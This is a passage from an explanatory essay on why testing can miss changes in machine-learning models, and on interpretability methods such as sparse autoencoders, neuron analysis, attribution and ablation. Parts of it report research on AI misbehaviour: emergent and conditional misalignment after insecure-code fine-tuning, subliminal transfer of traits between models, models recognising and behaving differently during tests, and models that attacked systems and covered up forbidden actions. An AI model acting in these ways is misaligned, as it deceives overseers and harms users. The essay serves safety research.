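Suppose a new version fails none of 10,000 independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of passing them all is (1 − p)^10,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.03%. So at 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, or 30,000 failures in 100 million uses.

When a large number of tests n produces no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a million therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. The same limit applies when a team compares two versions of a model. Rane's full-precision conversions flipped no predictions on 7,854 images, which rules out flip rates above about 0.04%. For the text classifier, with 1,938 sentences, the limit is 0.15%.

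The calculation relies on two assumptions that are easy to break. The tests have to be independent, so ten thousand rewordings of a hundred questions provide far less evidence than ten thousand separate questions. They also have to come from the same mix of inputs as real use. Ten thousand tests without a failure in an ordinary room put a limit on the failure rate in that room, but not on the failure rate when a thermometer breaks.

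### Equal on the test, different elsewhere

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on data from other sources.

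"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" (D'Amour et al., 2020) describes an experiment with 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed used in training. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, but any two of them gave different labels to 16% of the images. On heavily pixelated photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in more varied positions and settings, two copies gave different labels about half the time.

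The spread shows that the seed determined how each copy behaved on pixelated photographs, though nobody chooses a seed for that effect. If the training data alone had caused the failures, all 50 copies should have failed in much the same way. Larger models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Thirty copies of a much bigger image model disagreed on 6.4% of ImageNet images and 25.3% of ObjectNet images.

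D'Amour and colleagues compared ten models that screen photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and differed only in the random start of their fine-tuning. The models performed similarly on the standard test set, but their results varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. Their evidence from models that classify skin conditions is weaker, because only one of the four skin types they checked showed more variation between models than chance would easily explain.

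In the extreme case, a model can behave normally except under a rare condition, and a test set that never includes that condition cannot reveal the abnormal behavior.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Teams often fine-tune a model for one task and then test it only on that task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code, with no comment on the flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising Nazi ideology and asserting that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same fine-tuning.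 The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

Training on secure code did not have this effect. In tests by Betley and colleagues, neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a class. They therefore suspect that the intent the answers seem to show matters more than the code itself.

A test of coding skill would reveal little of such a change, and even a test aimed at misconduct can miss it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual questions, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix. When the researchers also told the model to format its answer as code, the rate was 22.3% for a mix with only 20% insecure code.

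GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers after training on the dataset in which users had asked for the insecure code, when the test prompts resembled the training prompts. This dataset was a control in the original study, and it may have seemed harmless there partly because the test questions did not resemble the training prompts.

### Traits that pass through numbers

Reading the training data first would not always prevent surprises like these. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told one copy of GPT-4.1 nano (the "teacher") to prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't in the right number format, then fine-tuned a second copy (the "student") on the lists. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

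The same thing happened with worse traits when the teacher was a GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned on insecure code. The researchers removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but about 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were still misaligned, roughly ten times the rate in the controls. When the student trained instead on the teacher's written reasoning about school mathematics, filtered to leave only correct and innocent-looking examples, the rate was about 8%. Cloud and colleagues call this transfer of traits *subliminal learning*.

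The transfer worked only when teacher and student started from the same model or a closely matched one. Suppose a single weight affects both how a model continues lists of numbers and its answers about animals. Making the teacher prefer owls moves this weight from 1.0 to 1.1, which also slightly shifts the numbers it produces. A student that starts at 1.0 and learns to match those numbers will raise the same weight, which will shift its answers about animals. In an unrelated model, matching the numbers would move other weights, with no particular effect on owls.

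Cloud and colleagues prove a general version for small training steps. For one common measure of error, the argument is short. Let Δ be the teacher's small change in weights, and let J be the table that shows how much each output on the number lists responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by JΔ. To reduce the squared difference, training moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped. The overlap between this move and the teacher's is

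Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

which is never negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change left its number lists untouched. So the student nearly always moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the lists contain.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied models with published weights. LoRA fine-tunes a model with fewer resources by leaving the original weights alone and training a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. The transfer from teacher to student was generally strongest at middling ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student of a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when the test began with the same standing instruction as the training. Without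 that instruction, the figure was 12.9%, close to the 8.9% measured before training.

LoRA can't fully explain the effect, since Cloud and colleagues also produced it in a small digit classifier. But if Nief and colleagues are right, accidental transfer between large models is less likely than the original experiments suggest. It would also be harder to test for, because a check that used the wrong prompt would find almost nothing.

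### What "without visible signals" can mean

The claim that a model can change "without visible signals" is true in three different senses, and they are not equally worrying.

Some changes to a network, such as altering the second neuron in the thermometer network, leave every output the same, so no test of the answers can find them. Such changes are probably rare outside constructed examples. Even Rane's full-precision conversions, which flipped no answers, moved some logits by up to 0.0045.

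Compression can also alter the logits without altering the chosen answers. Suppose "yes" leads "no" by 2.0 before compression and by 0.3 afterwards. The answer is still "yes", but a much smaller disturbance would now flip it. Comparing the two versions' logits can reveal this shift, but comparing only their answers can't. The shift matters sooner to a team that uses the scores themselves, for instance to raise an alarm above a fixed threshold.

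In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) measured a shift of this kind in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. They compressed it to 4 bits and asked 9,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contained a truck. Only 265 answers changed, and accuracy was 85.9%, against 86.1% for an 8-bit version. To measure the effect on the scores, they replaced the picture's internal representation with a fixed average and recorded how far the gap between the "yes" and "no" scores moved. On average, 8-bit compression moved the gap about 1% of the way towards this picture-free result, and 4-bit compression nearly 8%.

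The experiment shows that scores can move much more than a count of changed answers suggests. However, the data don't support the conclusion that the compressed model relies less on the picture. When the researchers used a plain grey image as the replacement, the movement towards the picture-free result largely vanished. The answers that flipped also matched the picture-free answers no more often than chance would predict.

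In the remaining sense, the change is visible only on inputs that nobody tried. The fine-tuned GPT-4o that praised Nazi ideology was easy to catch once a tester asked it about something other than code. This sense matters most to people who use a model, because the outputs are different and a user may eventually find them.

### How far better tests go

Many of these changes went undetected because the tests were crude, and there is good evidence that better tests help. Before making any conversions, Rane picked the 200 images on which an original model's margin was smallest. At least one of the 200 flipped in each of the 40 image-classifier builds that changed 0.5% or more of their answers, and none flipped in the builds that changed no answers. With 200 random images, at least one flipped in 38 of the 40 builds, so much of the gain comes from comparing answers one by one instead of comparing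 scores.

Testers can also alter an input in a way that should not affect the answer, then check whether the answer stays the same. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) presents a tool that does this for successive versions of a text classifier. In one case, where the task was to judge how one sentence relates to another, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%. But among 7,513 examples that both versions got right, the share of answers that stayed the same when extra spaces were added fell from 69% to 45%, a drop that the accuracy figures don't show.

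Testing for emergent misalignment better means asking more questions and reporting more than one number. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and scored them on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could have very different profiles across these behaviours, much as two models with equal accuracy can fail on different items. The researchers also measured general ability, because a model damaged by fine-tuning can give bad answers that look like misalignment. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so the random seed may account for some of the differences.

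All of these tests require a good idea of where to look. Near-ties are a good place to check after compression, which shifts margins by small amounts, but checking them would probably miss the effects of fine-tuning that overturns answers far from any tie. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' questions, so its margins would have given little reason to suspect those questions in advance. Alteron's checks caught trouble with spaces, capitals and typing errors because its developers had thought of them.

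Tests also become less informative over time. Barez and colleagues point out that benchmark questions leak into training data, and that a benchmark no longer reveals models' remaining faults once they reach top scores. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, in which case the test inputs don't represent real use, however many there are. More testing cannot fix this, nor can it reveal a change in mechanism that leaves every output the same.

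A model's history may reveal some of what testing misses. Cloud and colleagues suggest that safety evaluations may need to examine where a model and its training data came from, as well as how the model behaves. A team that knew its model had learned from the outputs of a misaligned one would have a reason to keep investigating even after it passed the standard tests.

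## Can a network be broken into parts with readable meanings?

To find a change that doesn't show up in any test, we have to look inside the network, which means first deciding which parts to examine. In the thermometer network, the neurons are the obvious choice because each one stands for something a person can name. If a large model's neurons were like that, finding what a new version had changed would mostly mean checking them one by one.

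For several years, much of the field believed that individual neurons were the wrong unit to study. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) cites as evidence a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* when it responds to things that seem unrelated.

A neuron can respond to several features even when its layer has room to give each feature its own neuron. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features to represent, "cat" and "car". It could use one neuron for each feature, or it could hold 0.7·cat + 0.7·car in the first neuron and 0.7·cat − 0.7·car in the second. In the second arrangement, each neuron responds to both features, but adding or subtracting the two activations recovers them. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes this case and two others in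 which neurons look mixed although the layer is not overcrowded. But overcrowding was the explanation that shaped most later research.

### Five features in two neurons

Under the *superposition hypothesis*, set out in Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a layer represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions, each of which is a fixed pattern of activation across the layer's neurons.

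In a layer with two neurons, for example, the activations are a point on a plane, with the first neuron's activation on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical. Five features can be represented as directions from the centre, spaced 72 degrees apart like the corners of a regular pentagon, with feature 1 pointing along the first neuron's axis. The layer stores an input by adding up the directions of the active features. A later layer reads a feature by measuring how far the point lies along that feature's direction. A feature of strength 1 adds cos 72° ≈ 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 to each of the other two.

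| Features active | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A later layer can clean up most of this by subtracting 0.31 from each reading and setting negatives to zero. When feature 1 is present alone, only its reading stays above zero. When features 1 and 2 are present together, only their two readings do. But when features 1 and 3 are present together, only feature 2's reading stays above zero, even though feature 2 is absent.

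Whether that matters depends on how often features are active together. If each of the five is independently active on 5% of inputs, two or more are active together only about 2% of the time. If each is active on half of all inputs, this rises to 81%, which makes the pentagon useless. The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* showed this pattern. When all five features were always active, training kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was inactive 90% of the time, training arranged all five in a pentagon.

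In a larger layer, such as one with 4,096 neurons, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64, so far more features could share the layer with little interference as long as few were active at once.

The pentagon also explains why a neuron might look polysemantic. The first neuron is positive for features 1, 2 and 5, which may have nothing in common except that they rarely occur together. On this account, researchers have to recover the five directions before they can understand the neuron, because studying it for longer will not help.

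### Training a second network to undo the overlap

The usual tool for this is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. If x is the list of activations, an SAE computes a strength for every item in the dictionary, then rebuilds x from those strengths:

f = max(0, W₁·x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂·f + b₂

Each column of W₂ is one item, a direction of length 1. Training reduces

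|x − x̂|² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations, and the second is a penalty, scaled by λ, on the total strength of the items used.

The sparsity penalty allows training to recover the features. Suppose only feature 2 of the pentagon is active, at strength 1. The dictionary can rebuild that point exactly as 1 × feature 2, with a penalty of λ, or as 1.62 × feature 1 plus 1.62 × feature 3, with a penalty of 3.24λ. Training favours the description with the lower penalty, which is the right one here. But when features 1 and 3 are active together, each at strength 1, the exact description with the lowest penalty is 0.62 × feature 2, which is wrong. The SAE method assumes that few features are active at a time, and a low training error doesn't confirm this.

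The penalty also creates a problem. Suppose a language model has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". A dictionary that matched these features would use both items on "short", each at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. But if the "short" item points halfway between the two directions, it can represent both features at a strength of about 1.41, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. The general item then stays at zero for "short", even though the word starts with S. Researchers call this *absorption*. A monitor that tracked the general item would miss such words, and its users couldn't predict those gaps from the item's name.

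The contents of a dictionary also depend on its size and on the random seed used in training. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a small dictionary had one item for base64, a way of writing computer files as letters and digits, while a larger dictionary for the same model had three. This *splitting* makes it hard to say how many features the model has. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with different seeds on the same data from Llama 3 8B and found that only about 30% of the items were shared. Barez and colleagues list these faults alongside duplicate items and dead ones, which never become active.

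SAEs also fail to rebuild a model's activations exactly. Researchers often replace the real activations with the rebuilt ones and report how much of the model's performance remains. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 12.0 with the layer set to zero, and 2.5 with the SAE in place. The SAE has "recovered" 95% of the loss, but a language model's loss falls so slowly with training that a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 can undo most of the training's effect. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. This conversion is rough because the right curve relating loss to compute is hard to find for a given model. Tracing a circuit requires inserting SAEs at several layers at once, which may increase the loss further.

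### SAEs on practical tasks

These faults would matter little if SAEs were still useful in practice. *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports tests of whether they are. One task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. On these unfamiliar prompts, a classifier that used only the SAE's items did worse than an ordinary probe trained directly on the activations. An SAE computes its items from the activations, so they gave the classifier no extra information, but the team had hoped that using a few readable items would make it less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

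In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), members of the same team report similarly poor results on unlearning, which means making a model forget something. They also regret measuring progress for much of 2024 by how far they could lower rebuilding error with fewer active items, without knowing how low the error had to be for the dictionary to be useful. They still consider SAEs useful for discovering things in a model that nobody was looking for.

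That use needs care too, because SAEs, among other methods, can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) make this point in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that predicted social emotions. A readable item is therefore weak evidence by itself. Researchers are still developing the method, and in June Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) described a new variant that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

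### The case for going back to neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers in the field had misread the evidence that first led them to use SAEs. Cammarata had helped produce some of that evidence.

Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah also found a circuit in InceptionV1 where a car feature appeared to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They took this for superposition, with the car feature stored among the dog neurons for later layers to retrieve. But Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

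Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with design improvements that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. The result held across a 300-fold range of network sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, with one neuron for cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds. Superposition predicts instead that a smaller network will combine more unrelated things in each neuron.

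The evidence from language models is more preliminary. In most current models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign separately as a *pole*. In Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started rated only about 1.7% of neurons in a language model as interpretable, even by its loosest measure.

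Much of the gap comes from what Cammarata treats as one job. A neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" grew during training to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a list of inputs that activate the neuron, "iy" and "do it yourself" would look unrelated. Cammarata calls this growth *recursive generalisation* and counts it as a single job with offshoots. This is risky because a determined reader can find a chain of associations between almost any two things. Tracking the neuron through training is a partial safeguard, because each link must then also appear in the training record.

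### Other evidence for readable neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned to neurons before Cammarata did. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they showed that explanations built from MLP neurons need no more parts than those built from SAE items. They used this result to trace circuits through the neurons without training a second network.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested Goodfire's claims more formally on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many alternative MLPs ("experts") and sends each token to a few of them. The researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero at every step, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a short description of each. Given only a neuron's description,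 a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though near misses would be a harder test than random text. There is better evidence for the descriptions' quality: a model used them to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's Fellows Program, examines what neurons output. An MLP neuron always writes the same list of numbers into the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so a neuron that served two unrelated concepts should push towards both whenever it was active. The paper reports this in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper.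 It looks polysemantic if judged only by when it is active, but its contribution is the same in both cases.

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning if they move it to most other layers. Facts are still spread across neurons, and making a model get one wrong usually requires changing many of them. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a reader could still understand them.

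### What remains unexplained

Goodfire's figure for weak activations came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families tested, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

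Goodfire's result depends partly on which neurons the researchers counted. They left out an expert that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. Bushnaq's complaint about SAEs also applies here, because a 2.9% rise in a good model's loss may represent a lot of training.

The choice of text matters as much as the choice of neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, judges an explanation by whether it predicts behaviour in novel situations better than reading the prompt does. It proposes testing the descriptions on gibberish, malicious prompts, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron's description could be right for ordinary text but wrong for the inputs that worry safety researchers.

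Some direct counter-evidence comes from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that AlexNet's neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata could answer that design improvements since then have made neurons easier to interpret. But readability would then depend on design choices that engineers make for other reasons and could reverse.

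Defenders of superposition also need to explain why smaller versions of InceptionV1 have broader neurons instead of more jumbled ones, and why dictionaries that take so much compute to train are no sparser than the neurons a model already has. The hypothesis may be right about a different part of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects overlapping directions in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among the neurons, where the interference would add too much noise. Neuron counts support the claim about the residual stream. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, and they all write into a stream of 5,376 numbers, so their directions must overlap. If Linsefors is right on both counts, the John neuron could be readable even though the stream it writes to is not.

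This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence so far. The claim that neurons are hopelessly tangled now looks wrong for the models researchers have examined closely. The 90% figure is much less certain because it comes from preliminary audits and, as Cammarata says, depends on the threshold for what counts as one thing.

### From readable parts to a readable whole

Suppose every neuron did have a correct one-line description. At 20 words each, descriptions of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token would total 5.7 million words. Nobody could read that much for every token, though software might search it. A reader would also learn little from the descriptions about how the neurons work together. The engineers of the MOS 6502 processor knew what every transistor did, but that knowledge alone wouldn't explain how a game that ran on it, such as Donkey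 Kong, works.

There may be no single list of a network's parts. Suppose a model represents a rabbit as the sum of "furry", "small" and "animal". One later step might check for "furry" and another for the whole combination, "rabbit", so the model uses all four features. But a dictionary that rebuilds activations by adding up its items can include either "rabbit" or the other three, because including all four would count the same activation twice. Such a dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly and still leave out a feature the model uses.

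These problems help explain why some researchers reacted coolly to Cammarata's essay. According to the news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because Hilton's is about how whole models work and Cammarata's is about labels for single neurons.

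Readable parts would still be useful. If researchers know what a neuron contributes, they can predict the effect of removing it and test that prediction. They can also compare the same neuron in two versions of a model. But labelling neurons doesn't establish whether a particular set of them is the only correct explanation of a behaviour.

### Building networks to be readable

Another option is to train a network so that its parts are simple from the start. Barez and colleagues group such methods by whether they make the features, the attention, or the weights sparse. Sparse weights are the easiest to picture, since a neuron with few non-zero weights has few connections to follow.

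Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They forced most of a small transformer's weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand in the sparsest models, and then removed everything a given task didn't need. One task was to close quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit was small enough to describe in full. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies that information to the place where the text ends. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

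These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of equal ability, and the researchers had not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Larger sparse models do offer a better trade-off between ability and readability. But companies are unlikely to spend a hundred times as much on a model that does the same thing, so for now sparse models are more useful for studying how small circuits work than for replacing large models.

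A more radical proposal is to replace neural networks with models based on logic or probability, in which every variable has a name. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that this would help less than it seems, because most of the apparent readability comes from the names. For example, a probability model of the two thermometers might have a variable called "thermometer 1 is broken" that explains why the readings sometimes differ. The model would make the same predictions if that name were replaced with a random string, because nothing in the mathematics ties the variable to broken thermometers. If the first thermometer hangs by a window, the variable may well switch on every sunny morning even though the thermometer works. Finding out what the variable tracks is the same problem as finding out what a neuron responds to. Wentworth extends the point to large programs written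 by people, where many bugs arise because a variable no longer holds what its name describes.

Probability models are usually smaller than neural networks, which is one reason people find them clearer in practice. Five unnamed variables are easier to understand than 5,000 unnamed neurons. A person who writes a model by hand also chooses what each variable is for, and the model's structure limits what it can compute. But these advantages belong to small models that someone designed. A probability model that matched a modern language model would have to learn most of its variables from data, perhaps billions of them, and those variables would have no names. Its structure might still help, as it would help to know that a network performs some standard calculation, but researchers would still have to discover what each part means.

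### Understanding the whole network or solving one problem

Researchers have to decide whether to keep working towards a complete account of a large model if one is a long way off. In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls *pragmatic interpretability*. In this approach, researchers start from a safety problem, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest method first.

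The team's example to follow came from Anthropic. In the company's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to this recognition, without needing to know how the rest of the model worked. When they subtracted that direction during the tests, the rate rose to about 8%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doesn't call for others to abandon reverse-engineering, and concedes that it might succeed with more time and investment.

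Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift a year later, and now favours research that could be useful within 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that developers can learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what was happening inside the models at the time. The announcement came ten days after the Fellows published their case for neurons, so the team evidently did not see more readable parts as enough reason to make full decomposition its main goal again.

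Critics of the change worry about what such a programme will fail to discover. One commenter on the DeepMind post asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to say in advance what their theories would be useful for. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more specifically that methods that look inside a model require more resources than methods that don't, yet the two compete directly on practical tasks. Research then survives if it wins that comparison, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model better.

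That objection has some force, particularly for undetected changes. The implausibly good rate of 0% gave the researchers investigating Sonnet 4.5 a clue about which direction to look for. Researchers have no such clue when a change doesn't affect any test score. A broad account of the model's parts might still reveal the change, which is a good reason to keep trying to produce one.

Neurons may be useful to both camps in the meantime, since they come with the model and need no labelled examples. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used them to detect harmful text. They generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier is therefore the better choice when a team knows which harm to look for and has examples of it, while neurons are more useful when nobody has thought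 to collect examples.

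## When is an explanation true of the network?

An explanation of a network can convince people and still be wrong. Researchers distinguish an explanation's *plausibility*, how convincing it seems, from its *faithfulness*, how closely it matches what the network computes. The claim that the thermometer network divides one reading by the other is plausible but unfaithful, because the network never divides. An explanation is *complete* when it includes everything the network uses to produce the behaviour being explained, so an account of the first thermometer neuron alone can be faithful but incomplete.

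An explanation is *identifiable* when the evidence fits it and no rival explanation, so identifiability depends on the evidence as well as the explanation. A network's outputs alone rarely identify a mechanism, and experiments inside the network often don't either.

### Dividing the credit between inputs

The simplest kind of explanation gives each input a share of the credit for an output. Suppose two thermometers always show the same reading, so x₁ = x₂, and a network outputs the first one, so f = x₁. A gradient measures how much the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. It is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so x₁ gets all the credit.

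SHAP, a widely used attribution method, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. It reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages these changes over every possible order. Suppose the readings average 0.5 and both thermometers now show 0.9, so there is a rise of 0.4 to divide between them. If SHAP reveals x₂ first, it has to fill in the missing x₁. One convention draws x₁ independently of x₂, so the expected output stays at 0.5. Another draws x₁ only from cases where x₂ is 0.9. In those cases x₁ is also 0.9, so the expected output rises to 0.9 before x₁ is revealed.

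| Order of revealing | Credit if x₁ ignores x₂ | Credit if x₁ must match x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | x₁: 0.4, x₂: 0 | x₁: 0.4, x₂: 0 |
| x₂, then x₁ | x₁: 0.4, x₂: 0 | x₁: 0, x₂: 0.4 |
| Average | x₁: 0.4, x₂: 0 | x₁: 0.2, x₂: 0.2 |

Both calculations are correct. The convention in the middle column credits the input that the network reads, but it requires running the network on impossible inputs, such as readings of 0.3 and 0.9. The convention in the right column uses only real data, but it would give the same equal split for a network that outputs x₂ or the average of the two, so it can't show which thermometer the network reads.

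This matters in practice when one input is a *spurious cue*, something that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with it. Let x₁ be a shadow on an X-ray and x₂ a mark that one hospital prints on images of its sickest patients. An equal split would then suggest that a network relies on the mark when it actually ignores it. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues planted cues in training data to test whether attribution and other methods would reveal them. The methods did poorly when users did not know which cue to look for, and attribution sometimes pointed to a cue that the model wasn't using.

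Attribution methods had already failed other tests, several of which Méloux and colleagues list in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. In a 2018 "sanity check", researchers replaced a model's trained weights with random ones, and some saliency maps still looked reasonable. In 2019, others altered images so that the maps changed drastically while the predictions stayed the same. A 2024 proof showed that no attribution method can meet a set of intuitive requirements across broad classes of models. Despite these results, a gradient still correctly describes what a small change to the input would do, but it is a mistake to use it to answer other questions, such as what the network would do without that input.

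The randomisation check is still useful for other methods. Méloux and colleagues applied it to probes that use the activations of BERT, a 2018 language model, to predict whether a film review is positive. Probes on every layer easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Presumably even a random network preserves traces of which words a review contains. When they probed Pythia-160m for the locations of places, the later layers beat layers with random weights. But much of the location information was already in the numbers the model starts with for each word, before any layer had processed them.

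### Removing a part to see what breaks

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it. Researchers can test whether it does with an *ablation*, in which they remove a component's activation or replace it with another value and see how the output changes. They can test a circuit the same way. If the behaviour survives when they ablate everything outside the circuit, the circuit is sufficient for it. If the behaviour also survives when they ablate the circuit itself, the circuit is incomplete, because something outside it can produce the same behaviour.

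Ablating parts one at a time can badly underestimate how much a part contributes. Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the right answer's logit and a second adds 0.5, but the second adds 3 whenever the first is missing. Removing the first head lowers the total only from 3.5 to 3, so it appears to contribute 0.5 when it actually added 3. Researchers found backup heads like this in GPT-2 in 2022, and others later named this kind of *self-repair* the hydra effect.

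The choice of replacement value can also reverse the result. In the rewritten thermometer network, h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ + 1) and z(different) = 2h₁ − h₂ + 1. In a room where the readings never differ by more than 0.1, h₂ is always close to 1. If we set it to zero, z(different) is at least 1 and the network always outputs "different", so the neuron looks essential. If we set it to 1, its typical value, z(different) is at most 0.2 and every output stays "same", so the neuron looks irrelevant.

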